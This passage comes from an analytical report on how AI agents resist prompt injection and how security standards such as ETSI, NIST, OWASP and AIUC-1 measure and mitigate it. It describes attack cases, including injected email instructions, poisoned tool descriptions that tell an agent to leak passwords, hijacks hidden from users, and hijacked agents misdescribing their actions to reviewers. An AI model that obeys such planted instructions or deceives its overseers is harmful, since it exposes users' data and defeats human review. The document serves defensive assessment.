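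That is about 3.4% of attempts, but the contest's headline measure was the success rate per user session, which was 12.7%. By that measure, the rate was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. Indirect attempts to make an agent take a forbidden action succeeded most often, at 36.8%. The email agent faces this kind of attack, so an overall average would make it look safer than it is.

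The organisers later replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. With one try, attackers got the models to break between 20% and 60% of the rules tested, and with ten tries most models broke nearly all of them. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to attack.

### What has improved in 2026

The best models are now much harder to hijack. The fairest evidence compares successive models on the same test. *Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises such a comparison from Anthropic's April results, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports one on a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect attacks.

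| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer's graphical interface, one attempt | Claude Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Operating a browser, 148 scenarios, no added safeguards | Claude Opus 4.6: 80.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 0.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Claude Opus 5: 2.0% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

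Anthropic's models improved greatly on these tests, while OpenAI's barely changed on the Gray Swan benchmark. So newer models aren't necessarily more resistant to attacks, and the 2025 contest showed much the same for more capable models.

Attack success rates also depend on what the agent is doing, so a vendor could truthfully report very different rates for the same model. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

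The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a similar split for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July. Attacks on its browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios in products with a feature called Auto Mode. Without the feature, the success rate was 3.7%, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

Progress has not been steady even within one company. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review, points out that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and accuses Anthropic of reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Both can be right, since the same Anthropic summary ranks Mythos 5 below Mythos Preview, though above Opus 4.8, on coding and computer-use safety.

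OpenAI has published lower attack success rates from its own tests. In August, 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find such attacks, generated the direct ones. By October, the rates for GPT-6 Sol were 0.01% and 2.87%, according to Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. If the tests stayed the same, indirect attacks became about a quarter less successful. They still succeed nearly 300 times as often as direct ones.

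These percentages can't be compared with Anthropic's because each company chose its own attacks, tasks and number of tries. VentureBeat compared safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic had published injection results for four settings, two of them with up to 200 attempts. OpenAI had published a single score for one setting, and Google had published none. A standard with a common reporting format would help buyers compare companies, even if it didn't stop the attacks.

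Independent tests are less flattering. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker rephrased, built up context and tried again. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the results:

| Model | Single message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
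| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Nova Micro's results show that a conversation doesn't always help the attacker. But no model resisted every attack, and the models rank differently depending on the test, so a buyer who relied on single-message scores could easily choose the wrong one. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of conversation attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) adds that the researchers had not seen this sort of difference between settings reported in any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

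The same pattern appears in attempts to get harmful answers out of newer models. *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Disguising the wording of a request almost never worked, but an adaptive search, which branches out from its more promising attempts, got Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5% of 7,826 harmful requests. Since then, OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, resists such attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer sessions.

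People are still finding indirect attacks too. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 contestants at Gray Swan made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without its user noticing, and broke all 13 models tested. By August Gray Swan had held six rounds of this contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a further three-week challenge against agents as companies deploy them. In November *FrontierBreach*, by the vendor PromptArmor, reported successful attacks on leading models from every provider during long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor has a product to sell, but its finding agrees with the contest results.

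### What a clean test result proves

If a tester attacks the email agent 300 times and never succeeds, the true success rate of attacks may still be above zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1% this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1% per attempt.

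This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts. The Opus 4.6 coding result, zero successes in 200 attempts, gives a bound of 1.5%. If each of Opus 5's 129 browser scenarios counts as one trial, the bound is 2.3%. Establishing a rate below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean attempts.

One per cent is a poor guarantee against someone who can keep trying. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

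1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63,

or 63%, and sending 100 emails costs almost nothing. At 2.3% it is 90%.

Repeated attempts in real tests are usually not independent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers beat Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Independent attempts at 4.7% would have given 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Some scenarios are probably much harder than others, so trying again helps a lot in some and hardly at all in the rest. CAISI found the same pattern when it repeated five hijacking tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, while independent attempts at 57% would have raised it to nearly 100%.

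An attacker who only repeats old attacks therefore does worse than the 63% calculation suggests, but an adaptive attacker can do much better. The 1% bound applies only to the mixture of attacks in the test, which an attacker need not use. Suppose five of 1,000 possible messages always hijack the agent and the rest never do. A tester who picks messages at random succeeds 0.5% of the time and has a 22% chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts. An attacker who finds one of the five succeeds every time, including against other companies that use the same agent.

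Reuse on that scale is realistic. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. One reusable template got Gemini 1.5 Flash to break 58% of the rules tested.

Even the count of 300 attempts may be misleading. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Failed attempts may be repeats too. If the 300 attempts are ten different attacks, each tried 30 times, the evidence about new attacks is closer to that of ten trials, and the bound rises from 1% to 26%. Zorz also reports that training agents on more attacks had left them easier to hijack, so a longer list of attacks is not necessarily better for training.

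The scoring can also be wrong. Testers often use a classifier to decide whether an attack worked, but Nasr and colleagues found that attacks could fool these classifiers, so they checked their own successes by hand. They conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust. It can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken", which is stronger evidence of robustness when the testers have tried very hard.

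### Judging whether a system "withstands" attacks

A conformity assessment has to turn this kind of evidence into a pass or a fail. The method for judging ETSI's undefined "withstand" clause belongs in TS 104 216, the specification for assessors, which Wired-Gov described in January 2026 as still in development. The same announcement listed indirect prompt injection among the threats that the baseline standard covers, though no provision names it. A buyer who reads that will want an assessor to have checked more than documents.

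An assessor could audit the vendor's process, which for the email agent would mean reading the threat model, test reports and records of fixes, and perhaps interviewing staff. This is fairly cheap, two auditors will usually reach similar conclusions, and it identifies companies that have done nothing. But the developers of most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke would probably have passed, because they had tested their work and recorded attack success rates near zero.

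Testing whether attacks succeed is closer to what a buyer wants to know, but the clause then needs a numerical threshold. It might require, with 95% confidence, that attacks succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts by testers who know the defence and have a week to attack it. Three hundred varied attempts with no success would meet this requirement. If the rules allowed one success, the assessor would need about 470 attempts.

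A threshold like this produces errors in both directions. A good agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. A worse agent with a rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing, which rises to 40% if the vendor can take the test ten times and submit the best result. The assessor therefore has to count every attempt, including those from earlier rounds.

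Human testers find attacks that automated tools miss. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, they succeeded in every scenario, against 69% for an automated search. But two teams will find different attacks, so the same agent could pass with one assessor and fail with another. A fixed set of attacks tests every vendor the same way, but vendors eventually train for it. Contests partly address this by bringing in many attackers at once, which is why NIST recommends them as a complement to benchmarks, but they are hard to organise for every small vendor.

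A test result also applies only to the version and settings tested. A certificate for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on would mislead a customer who turned reasoning off. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes one model released in two forms, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards, so a result for one form doesn't apply to the other.

The assessor could instead check the design, for example the rule that no message goes to an unapproved address without a person's consent. This means inspecting the software that enforces the rule, looking for other ways data could leave, and trying to bypass the rule. Unlike a test result, the finding holds for new attacks, but it covers only the harm the rule is meant to prevent, so an agent could pass and still write a misleading summary. The assessor also needs access to the code and permissions, which vendors may be reluctant to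 give.

For actions that are hard to undo, "withstand" seems best read as requiring a check of the design, since even a 0.1% success rate is too high if the attacker can try 10,000 times. Testing suits harms that no design rule covers, where a numerical limit is more honest than an absolute promise. Audits are most useful for what happens after the assessment, such as updates, new tools and complaints.

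Cisco's researchers propose that a developer hold back a new model for further review if the success rate of the attacks that already work most often rises by more than three percentage points, SC Media reports. They also want a manual review when the success rates of single-message and conversation attacks differ by more than 15 points. Eight of the 15 models they tested exceeded that limit. The thresholds are arbitrary, but an assessor could apply them, whereas a requirement to "withstand" attacks is hard to apply.

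### Limiting the damage after an attack succeeds

OWASP advises designers to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model. The usual controls on what a fooled model can do are least privilege, which gives the agent only the permissions it needs, and human approval of risky actions.

The five hijacking tasks that CAISI repeated are a useful check on these controls. CAISI tested only the attacks, but we can tell fairly clearly which permission limits would have stopped each task from what it needs to do.

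| What the hijacked agent has to do | Agent cannot send mail or run programs | Agent can send mail only to approved addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Send a harmless email to a stranger | Stopped | Stopped |
| Download and run a malicious program | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Send a login code to a stranger | Stopped | Stopped |
| Send phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting | Stopped | Probably not stopped, if colleagues are on the list |
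| Email out the user's five largest files, delete them, and send the user a ransom demand | Theft and demand stopped, deletion not | Theft stopped, deletion and demand not |

Removing the permissions stops most of these attacks however persuasive the injected text is, so it hardly matters whether the success rate is 57% or 80%. The approved list is a weaker defence, mainly because people inside the company can be targets. The deletion shows how easy it is to focus on leaks and forget that an agent can also destroy things.

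Least privilege makes an agent less useful. An email agent that can't send mail can only write drafts. For some companies this would be a small loss, but a customer-service team that wanted replies at three in the morning would still need staff on duty to send them. Designs such as CaMeL reduce the loss by allowing an action when the data behind it comes from a trusted source, though some tasks still need a person.

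Suppose 1,000 employees each have an agent that sends 20 messages a day, and staff take ten seconds to check and approve each message. They would spend about 56 hours a day on approvals. If they checked only messages to outside addresses, and these were a tenth of the total, the time would fall to under six hours.

The demand on a reviewer's attention is harder to estimate. If attackers hijack the agent in 2% of attempts and the reviewer catches 90% of the resulting messages, 0.2% of attempts succeed. If the reviewer has approved thousands of legitimate messages and now catches only 30%, 1.4% succeed, and most of the benefit of review is lost. These numbers are invented, but reviewers could plausibly become less attentive in this way.

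Approval also works only if the reviewer sees what the agent is about to do. The contest that Dziemian describes asked attackers to hide the hijacking from the user, and they managed it with every model. A person who reads only the agent's account could therefore miss the hijacking. The approval screen should show the actual recipient and attachment, and ordinary software should produce it, since a hijacked model could misdescribe the message.

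Companies can automate part of the approval. Anthropic's Auto Mode has one layer that looks for hidden instructions in incoming data and another that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. The Decoder credits the two together with reducing browser attacks on Opus 5 from 3.7% to zero. Published results don't separate the layers, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from blocking actions.

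Earlier safeguards helped by very different amounts. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that they cut the number of browser scenarios in which attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded from 119 of 148 to 11. In the graphical-interface test, they reduced the success rate after 200 attempts by only about a quarter. A standard that only required "safeguards" would accept either result. The success rates also don't count the legitimate actions that a safeguard blocks by mistake, which lead staff to switch it off.

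Some actions need neither a ban nor a reviewer because the company can undo them. If the agent moves deleted files to a folder that it cannot empty, staff can restore the files deleted in the last of CAISI's five tasks. A ten-minute delay on outside mail would let staff stop a message they notice, and would barely affect most correspondence. Neither measure helps once passwords have been sent outside the company, so approval is best kept for sending data outside, running programs and moving money.

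## How quickly attacks change and standards are revised

Requiring a person's approval before an agent sends data externally may be a good control, but a standard can spread it only after the publisher adds it and organisations adopt the revised version. This can take years, and attackers keep inventing new methods in the meantime.

### From draft to adoption

A publisher usually drafts a text, invites comments, revises it and publishes it. A European Standard also needs a vote by national standards bodies, which then adopt it in their own countries. The time this takes varies a lot, even within one organisation.

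NIST (2019) released the first draft of its taxonomy on 30 October 2019 and took comments for three months. In December 2020, NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, was still reviewing them. The draft never became a final report, and Vassilev and colleagues replaced it with a new one on 8 March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

The second attempt went much faster. NIST accepted comments for nearly seven months because it wanted extensive public involvement (Mitchell, 2023, *NIST closes comment period on draft report addressing ‘adversarial machine learning’*). It published the final edition about three months later, on 4 January 2024. The next edition came out on 24 March 2025 (National Law Review, *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*). Eight days later, NIST replaced the file with a corrected one, mainly to update the affiliations of Vassilev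 and colleagues. When an error turned up in June, NIST left the fix to a future revision.

| Date | Stage of NIST's taxonomy | Months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2019 | First draft | – |
| 8 March 2023 | Replacement draft | 40 |
| 4 January 2024 | First final edition | 10 |
| 24 March 2025 | Second final edition | 14.5 |
| 9 November 2026 | Draft of the third edition | 19.5 |

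The comment period for the current draft is 39 days, less than a fifth as long as the one in 2023. If NIST again takes 96 days to finish after comments close on 18 December, the final edition will appear in late March 2027, two years after the edition it replaces.

ETSI published its baseline as a technical specification in April 2025. On 8 September it started the approval procedure for European Standards, in which national bodies comment and vote at the same time. It adopted the standard when the vote closed on 8 December, and national bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

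| Stage | NIST's taxonomy | ETSI's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 37 months, from the end of comments on the 2019 draft to the 2023 draft | About 5 months, from the specification to the text for the vote |
| Comment | 3 months, then nearly 7 months, now 39 days | 3 months, together with the vote |
| Vote | None | 3 months |
| Final publication | About 3 months after comments closed in 2023 | In the month when the vote closed |
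| National adoption | None | Almost 10 months |

ETSI's drafting time understates how long the work took, because the specification grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government had already written. A definition in the European Standard still refers to "the voluntary Code".

Some of the standard's references were also out of date when ETSI adopted it. It cites the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for more than eight months. Its reference list includes a 2022 draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework alongside the final version that replaced it. None of the references is binding, so this does little direct harm, but a developer who follows the outdated ones will read older advice.

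ETSI's own rules provide a simple way to keep references current. A reference with a date or edition number points only to that version, while a reference with neither points to the latest one. ETSI cites MITRE's list of mitigations and OWASP's AI Exchange without dates, so these two references stay current without ETSI having to revise its standard. But the publisher of a cited document can then change what readers of the standard see. This is acceptable for background reading but would be awkward for a requirement that companies must pass an audit against.

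### How long two attacks waited for an entry

Two attacks on agents give a rough measure of the lag. Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection under that name in February 2023, and the security firm Invariant Labs reported poisoned tool descriptions on 1 April 2025.

An agent learns what its tools do by reading a short description of each one, often supplied by an outside server. Suppose the email agent connects to a calendar service. The attacker who runs it writes in the tool's description that, before adding any event, the agent must find the user's passwords and put them in the event's notes. The user sees a button marked "add event", but the model reads the full description and may comply. The attacker can also supply a harmless description at first and change it after the company approves the tool.

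| | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First public description | February 2023 | April 2025 |
| First recorded use | March 2023, as a prank | Uncertain |
| OWASP entry | August 2023 (5 months) | December 2025 (8 months) |
| ATLAS entry | Autumn 2023 (about 8 months) | Early 2026 (about 10 months) |
| NIST taxonomy entry | January 2024 (10 months) | November 2026 at the earliest (at least 19 months) |
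| ETSI baseline entry | April 2025 (26 months), in the introduction only | None after 20 months |

The dates of first use are the least reliable part of the table. The prank was by Mark Riedl, a computer scientist who hid text on his own web page and got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to call him an expert on time travel. The first criminal use is much harder to date, because victims may never find the message that fooled their system and rarely publish it if they do. For attacks through tool descriptions, an early candidate is postmark-mcp, a package that agents use to send email. In September 2025 it was found to be copying every message to an outside address. But its author had put the theft in the code, so the agent didn't need to be fooled and the case doesn't strictly count.

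NIST was unlucky with the timing of both attacks. The paper by Greshake and colleagues came out 13 days before the 2023 draft, presumably too late to affect it, and Invariant's warning came eight days after the 2025 edition. The next edition is the draft of November 2026, so NIST's lag on the second attack is at least 19 months, even if the draft covers it. OWASP and MITRE responded faster to both attacks, probably because they can add an entry without revising the whole document.

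The table also depends on how finely the attacks are divided. If the categories are broad, a poisoned tool description can be classed as indirect prompt injection, which the January 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy named before anyone had described poisoned tool descriptions. A specific entry is still useful, because a company that screens incoming email may not think to screen its tools.

A standard may already have a control against an attack that it lists late. ETSI allows an agent only the permissions it needs, and that rule applied to both attacks from the start. ETSI's provision 5.1.2-4 requires a security risk assessment of any external component, which would include the calendar service. But an assessor who knew nothing about poisoned descriptions might check the service's code and never read its descriptions.

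Two attacks are a small sample, and I chose them because they turned out to matter. Many published attacks work against one model for a few months and then disappear. A publisher that waits a year avoids adding those to its standard, an advantage of slow revision that these figures can't measure.

### What changed in NIST's new draft

Vassilev and colleagues covered agents only briefly in the 2025 edition. NIST's new draft focuses on them and has a separate index of attacks on agents, so people can cite each attack by its own entry. This should help auditors and the writers of other standards.

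Vassilev and colleagues have kept the basic structure of the 2025 edition, and NIST describes the taxonomy's purpose in almost the same words as in 2019. That is a good sign for organisations that have built their own documents around it.

However, NIST has changed the document's number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102 and now calls the AI 100-2 series historical. Anyone who maintains a crosswalk, a table that matches one standard's requirements to another's, will have to check its references.

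OWASP numbers its risks by rank, which causes a similar problem. Excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition and is now third. If a company policy refers to "risk 6" without a year, readers with different editions will take it to mean different risks.

### Releasing new versions more often

Suppose a publisher issues an edition every *T* months, and *L* months pass between the last change to its list of attacks and publication. An attack that appears just before the list closes waits *L* months for an entry, and one that appears just after waits *L* + *T*. The average wait is

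*L* + *T*/2.

If a standard has a new edition every 18 months and each takes six months to prepare, which is roughly NIST's pace, the average wait for a new attack to be covered is 15 months and the longest is 24. With quarterly releases and one month of preparation, the average is 2.5 months and the longest is four. More frequent releases and shorter preparation both reduce the wait. With quarterly releases but six months of preparation, the average would be 7.5 months.

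How much quick revision helps depends on how fast attackers change their methods. If 2% of attacks moved to newly invented techniques each month, the slower publisher's current edition would, on average, omit the techniques used in about 26% of attacks, and the quarterly one about 5%. At 0.5% a month, the figures would be about 7% and 1%. Nobody has good data on the rate. If most attackers reuse old methods, as seems likely, quick revision matters mainly to organisations that skilled attackers single out.

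AIUC-1 is the most ambitious attempt at a standard for AI agents that keeps up with changing attacks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. In July 2026 the company sent the text and its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The 15 July release has 51 requirements in force, covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

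The same text records an earlier update, in the first quarter of 2026, that merged two requirements into others. So AIUC revised the standard at least twice in less than seven months, which fits a quarterly schedule. The three-month interval in the requirements applies to testing. Companies must have outsiders test their agents at least every three months for problems such as harmful outputs, invented facts and unsafe tool calls, and must test against adversarial inputs at least quarterly. A full reassessment takes place every year.

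AIUC keeps the numbers of the two merged requirements, marks them as retired and names the requirements that replaced them, so readers can still understand old audit reports. It also publishes a changelog.

Frequent releases have not kept every part of AIUC-1 current. Requirement B001, on adversarial testing, suggests drawing on the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although the 2025 edition had been out for almost 16 months when AIUC published this release. The company knew about the newer edition, since it cited it in a letter to the Financial Stability Board a week later. Somebody still has to reread the older text, and a quarterly schedule can easily draw attention to the additions instead.

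AIUC-1 covers poisoned tool descriptions much better than ETSI does. Requirement B006 includes monitoring approved tool definitions for unauthorised changes, which would catch the attacker who rewrites the calendar service's description. But AIUC makes this control optional, and it wouldn't catch a description that was malicious from the start. Another control under B006 restricts agents to approved services, which would help if whoever approves them reads the descriptions.

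### What speed costs

AIUC can move quickly largely because it doesn't need anyone else's consent. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, accredits the auditors, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. The post compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

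AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would fall on their own insurance business, which gives them a reason to add new attacks to the standard promptly. This incentive is weaker where a policy excludes the loss or sets a low limit. The company acknowledges its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few testing firms can create "correlated false confidence".

A vote gives a standard a different kind of authority. Every national body could object to ETSI's text before having to adopt it, and a company that dislikes a provision can't easily blame a competitor for it. But voting is slow, and vendors whose products would fail a new requirement have an incentive to delay the vote further.

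Organisations that follow a standard also spend staff time on each revision. Suppose a company needs ten working days to read each release, compare it with its own policies and explain it to staff, plus three days for each changed requirement. If 12 requirements change in a year, a single annual release takes 46 days and quarterly releases take 76. A large software company would hardly notice the extra 30 days, but a firm with one security engineer might put off reading the updates.

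Annual audits also limit the benefit of revising a standard quickly. If a company has to meet a new requirement only at its next audit, the average delay grows by six months, from 15 to 21 months for the slower publisher and from 2.5 to 8.5 months for the quarterly one. Auditing against each release as it appears would remove the extra six months, but the auditor would have to learn a new text every quarter, and two certificates issued six months apart would be based on different requirements. A buyer comparing two vendors would need to know which version each had passed.

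AIUC recommends recording the version of the assessment criteria alongside the configuration tested. It also suggests that financial institutions reassess an AI system after a material change, such as a new model, tool or permission, or a change in the threats it faces. If a company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected, AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one. For the email agent, news of poisoned tool descriptions would lead to a check of its connected services, and the rest of the certificate could remain valid.

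### General wording

A publisher can avoid many revisions by not naming particular attacks in its requirements. ETSI's vague provision that systems must "withstand" attacks will be as current in ten years as it is today. But the three attacks ETSI gives as examples under threat modelling already look dated, because researchers had described all of them well before ChatGPT was released.

General wording also moves the work of tracking new attacks from a standard's publisher to the organisations that use it. ETSI requires organisations to review and update their security training regularly, for example when substantial new threats emerge, and to make all staff keep up with the latest threats to AI. Thousands of companies then have to track new attacks separately. ETSI doesn't define "regularly", whereas AIUC-1 requires testing at least quarterly.

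Leaving terms undefined has similar advantages and risks. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a guide to applying its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, does not define "AI". *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* (Farmer, 2026) explains that this allows a broad interpretation as the field evolves. That does no harm in voluntary guidance. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", and this omission matters more because the vendor can decide which of its products count as agents and which to submit for certification. AIUC could easily fix this, since it proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board.

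Rules that block a harm without naming the attack, such as requiring a person's approval before private data leaves the company, last longer than lists of attacks. But these rules also become outdated when agents gain new abilities. For example, an approval rule that covers only email wouldn't stop an agent from leaking passwords in the notes of a calendar event.

### Annexes with their own schedule

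A publisher can also keep the main text stable and put the details that change in separate documents, as ETSI already does. Its standard contains the requirements, while a report, TR 104 128, gives examples of how to implement them, and a specification, TS 104 216, explains how to assess them. ETSI's technical committee can approve reports and specifications itself, without the national vote that a European Standard needs.

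NIST uses the same approach. The Cyber AI Profile adds guidance on AI to the Cybersecurity Framework without replacing it, and NIST gave the public 45 days to comment on the preliminary draft. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency may also split its incident-handling guide. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST could then revise its advice on misbehaving agents without reopening Part A.

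A standard and its supporting documents can be finished at different times. ETSI's standard describes TS 104 216 as a document that "provides guidance" to assessors, but that specification was still unfinished a month after ETSI adopted the standard. For a time, companies could follow the requirements but had no agreed method for checking whether they met them.

It is harder to decide whether an annex should be binding. If it only gives examples, a committee can revise it in weeks, but companies can ignore it. If it adds obligations, companies that agreed to the main text can reasonably object that a small committee is changing the terms without a vote. Publishers could compromise by letting the committee add attacks that assessors must test for, while still requiring a vote on any new kind of control. For example, if the committee added poisoned tool descriptions, assessors would have to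 test the rule on outgoing data against them, but the rule would stay the same.

The compromise could also stagger when new tests apply. Companies seeking a first certificate would face them at once, and those that already have one would face them at their next scheduled test, or within 30 days if criminals are already using the attack. With quarterly updates and a month of preparation, ETSI could have listed poisoned tool descriptions by August 2025, before national bodies started voting on the main text.

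## How differences between organisations affect coverage

Several companies usually share the work of securing an AI product, so the company that tests for poisoned tool descriptions may not be able to fix what it finds. A standard can also miss systems inside a company that follows it, because staff often set up AI tools without telling anyone.

### One model, three companies

Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it. A software vendor builds an email agent on that model, and a business buys the agent for its staff. ETSI defines a developer as anyone responsible for creating or adapting an AI model or system, so the first two companies are both developers. The business is a system operator. The vendor may be one too, because ETSI's definition of a system operator includes firms that deploy AI for other organisations under contract.

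Each company can apply different controls against hidden instructions in email:

| Control | Model developer | Software vendor | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist the instructions | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Keep untrusted text away from the agent's tools | No | Yes | No |
| Stop the agent from sending mail | No | Yes | Yes, if the vendor offers the setting |
| Have a person approve outgoing messages | No | Builds the approval screen | Turns it on and supplies the reviewers |
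| Watch the mail server for unusual traffic | No | No | Yes |

A standard addressed to "the organisation" would require the business to provide controls that only the other two can provide. ETSI avoids some of this by naming roles, but developers and operators still share several important duties, including the duty to make a system "withstand" attacks. The business can't retrain the model and the developer can't see how the business has configured the agent, so each has some excuse for leaving the problem to the other.

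ETSI's rule that developers warn operators of threats the developers cannot resolve is meant to connect the two groups, but it is unclear whom to warn when both a model developer and an agent vendor are involved. If the vendor counts only as a developer, the rule read literally would have the model developer warn the business operating the agent, with which it may have no contract, rather than the vendor, which could redesign the agent.

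The warning can also contain very little information. ETSI recommends but does not require that it describe the risks, their potential impact and what to do about them, and that developers share their test findings. A notice that "language models may be vulnerable to prompt injection" would arguably satisfy the requirement, though the business would learn much more from the attack success rate.

The standard requires developers to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but it does not require operators to report attacks to them. This is a weakness because an attack that works on one customer's agent may also work on every other customer's.

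The business could conform to the standard even if its vendor does not follow it, because ETSI's provision 5.1.2-7 requires due diligence on an external provider but only recommends ensuring that the provider follows the standard.

### Who sees the attack

Evidence of an attack is also spread across companies. The model developer may see text from thousands of customers, so it is well placed to notice when the same malicious template recurs, but it can't easily tell whether a particular file should have gone to a particular address. The business using the model can tell, but may never see the text that caused the model to send the file.

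Parnes, an executive at the security vendor Mitiga, points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of the systems the agent touched, such as the identity provider and cloud services. An investigator needs both. Parnes advises treating the agent's account of its actions as a claim to be checked against the receiving system's log.

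ETSI sets no minimum period for keeping logs. According to Parnes, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving its agents. A victim that deleted its logs after 60 days would have had no logs of the breach left to check.

Even a complete log may not identify who took an action. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) describes findings from Nudge Security, which sells tools for tracking the software employees use. Many agents run on the credentials of the employee who created them, so the log shows that employee's name. If Anna's account forwarded a password file, the business can't tell from the log whether Anna, her agent or a thief with her login did it.

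ETSI's logging rule doesn't require the log to distinguish an agent from the employee whose account it uses. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, proposes giving every agent its own identity. When an agent works for one person, each request would also carry that person's identity, and the agent could do only what both are allowed to do. The logs would then show both names.

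### Three uses of the same model

The same model can need very different protection depending on what its owner connects it to. It might run a retailer's public chatbot, a coding agent with access to a company's software repository, or a hospital tool that reads patients' messages and ranks them by urgency.

Anyone can type into a retailer's chatbot, so its attackers are mostly its users. They might make it say something offensive, reveal the retailer's hidden instructions or run up the computing bill. If the bot has no tools and reads nothing but the conversation, an attacker can't use it to reach anything else.

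The coding agent's users are employees, who are mostly trustworthy, but it reads material that strangers wrote. Someone could file a bug report telling the agent to copy the repository's passwords into a web address and open it. Thakker would let an infrastructure agent propose changes but not apply them, because they should go through the same review as a human engineer's changes. That would stop malicious code from going live, but it wouldn't stop the password leak. Preventing the leak requires limiting which sites the agent can contact.

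Some patients will exaggerate their symptoms to the hospital's triage tool to be seen sooner, as they can with a nurse. An attacker could do much more harm by poisoning the training data so that the tool ranks a whole group of patients too low, or by taking the tool offline on a busy night. Poisoning would be especially hard to notice because a patient in the wrong place in the queue looks like an ordinary mistake. If the hospital adapts the model using its own patients' records, it becomes a developer under ETSI's definition and also has to guard against attackers extracting those records.

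Suppose a publisher wrote one list of six controls for all three:

| Control | Public chatbot | Coding agent | Hospital triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on messages per user | Needed | Little use | Little use |
| Filter that refuses messages about drugs or self-harm | Needed | Little use | Harmful |
| Isolated environment with approved network destinations | Little use | Needed | Little use |
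| Separate identity and short-lived credentials | Little use | Needed | Needed to read records |
| Person checks the result before it takes effect | Impractical | Needed before code goes live | Needed for low-urgency ratings |
| Staffed fallback if the tool fails | Little use | Little use | Needed |

Only eight of the 18 combinations are needed, and none of the six controls is needed in all three places. The filter is the clearest example, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss an overdose annoys a few customers, whereas a triage tool that refuses a message saying "I took forty tablets" has failed at its job. The table entries are judgements, and a hospital security team might change some of them, but probably not the one for the filter in the triage tool.

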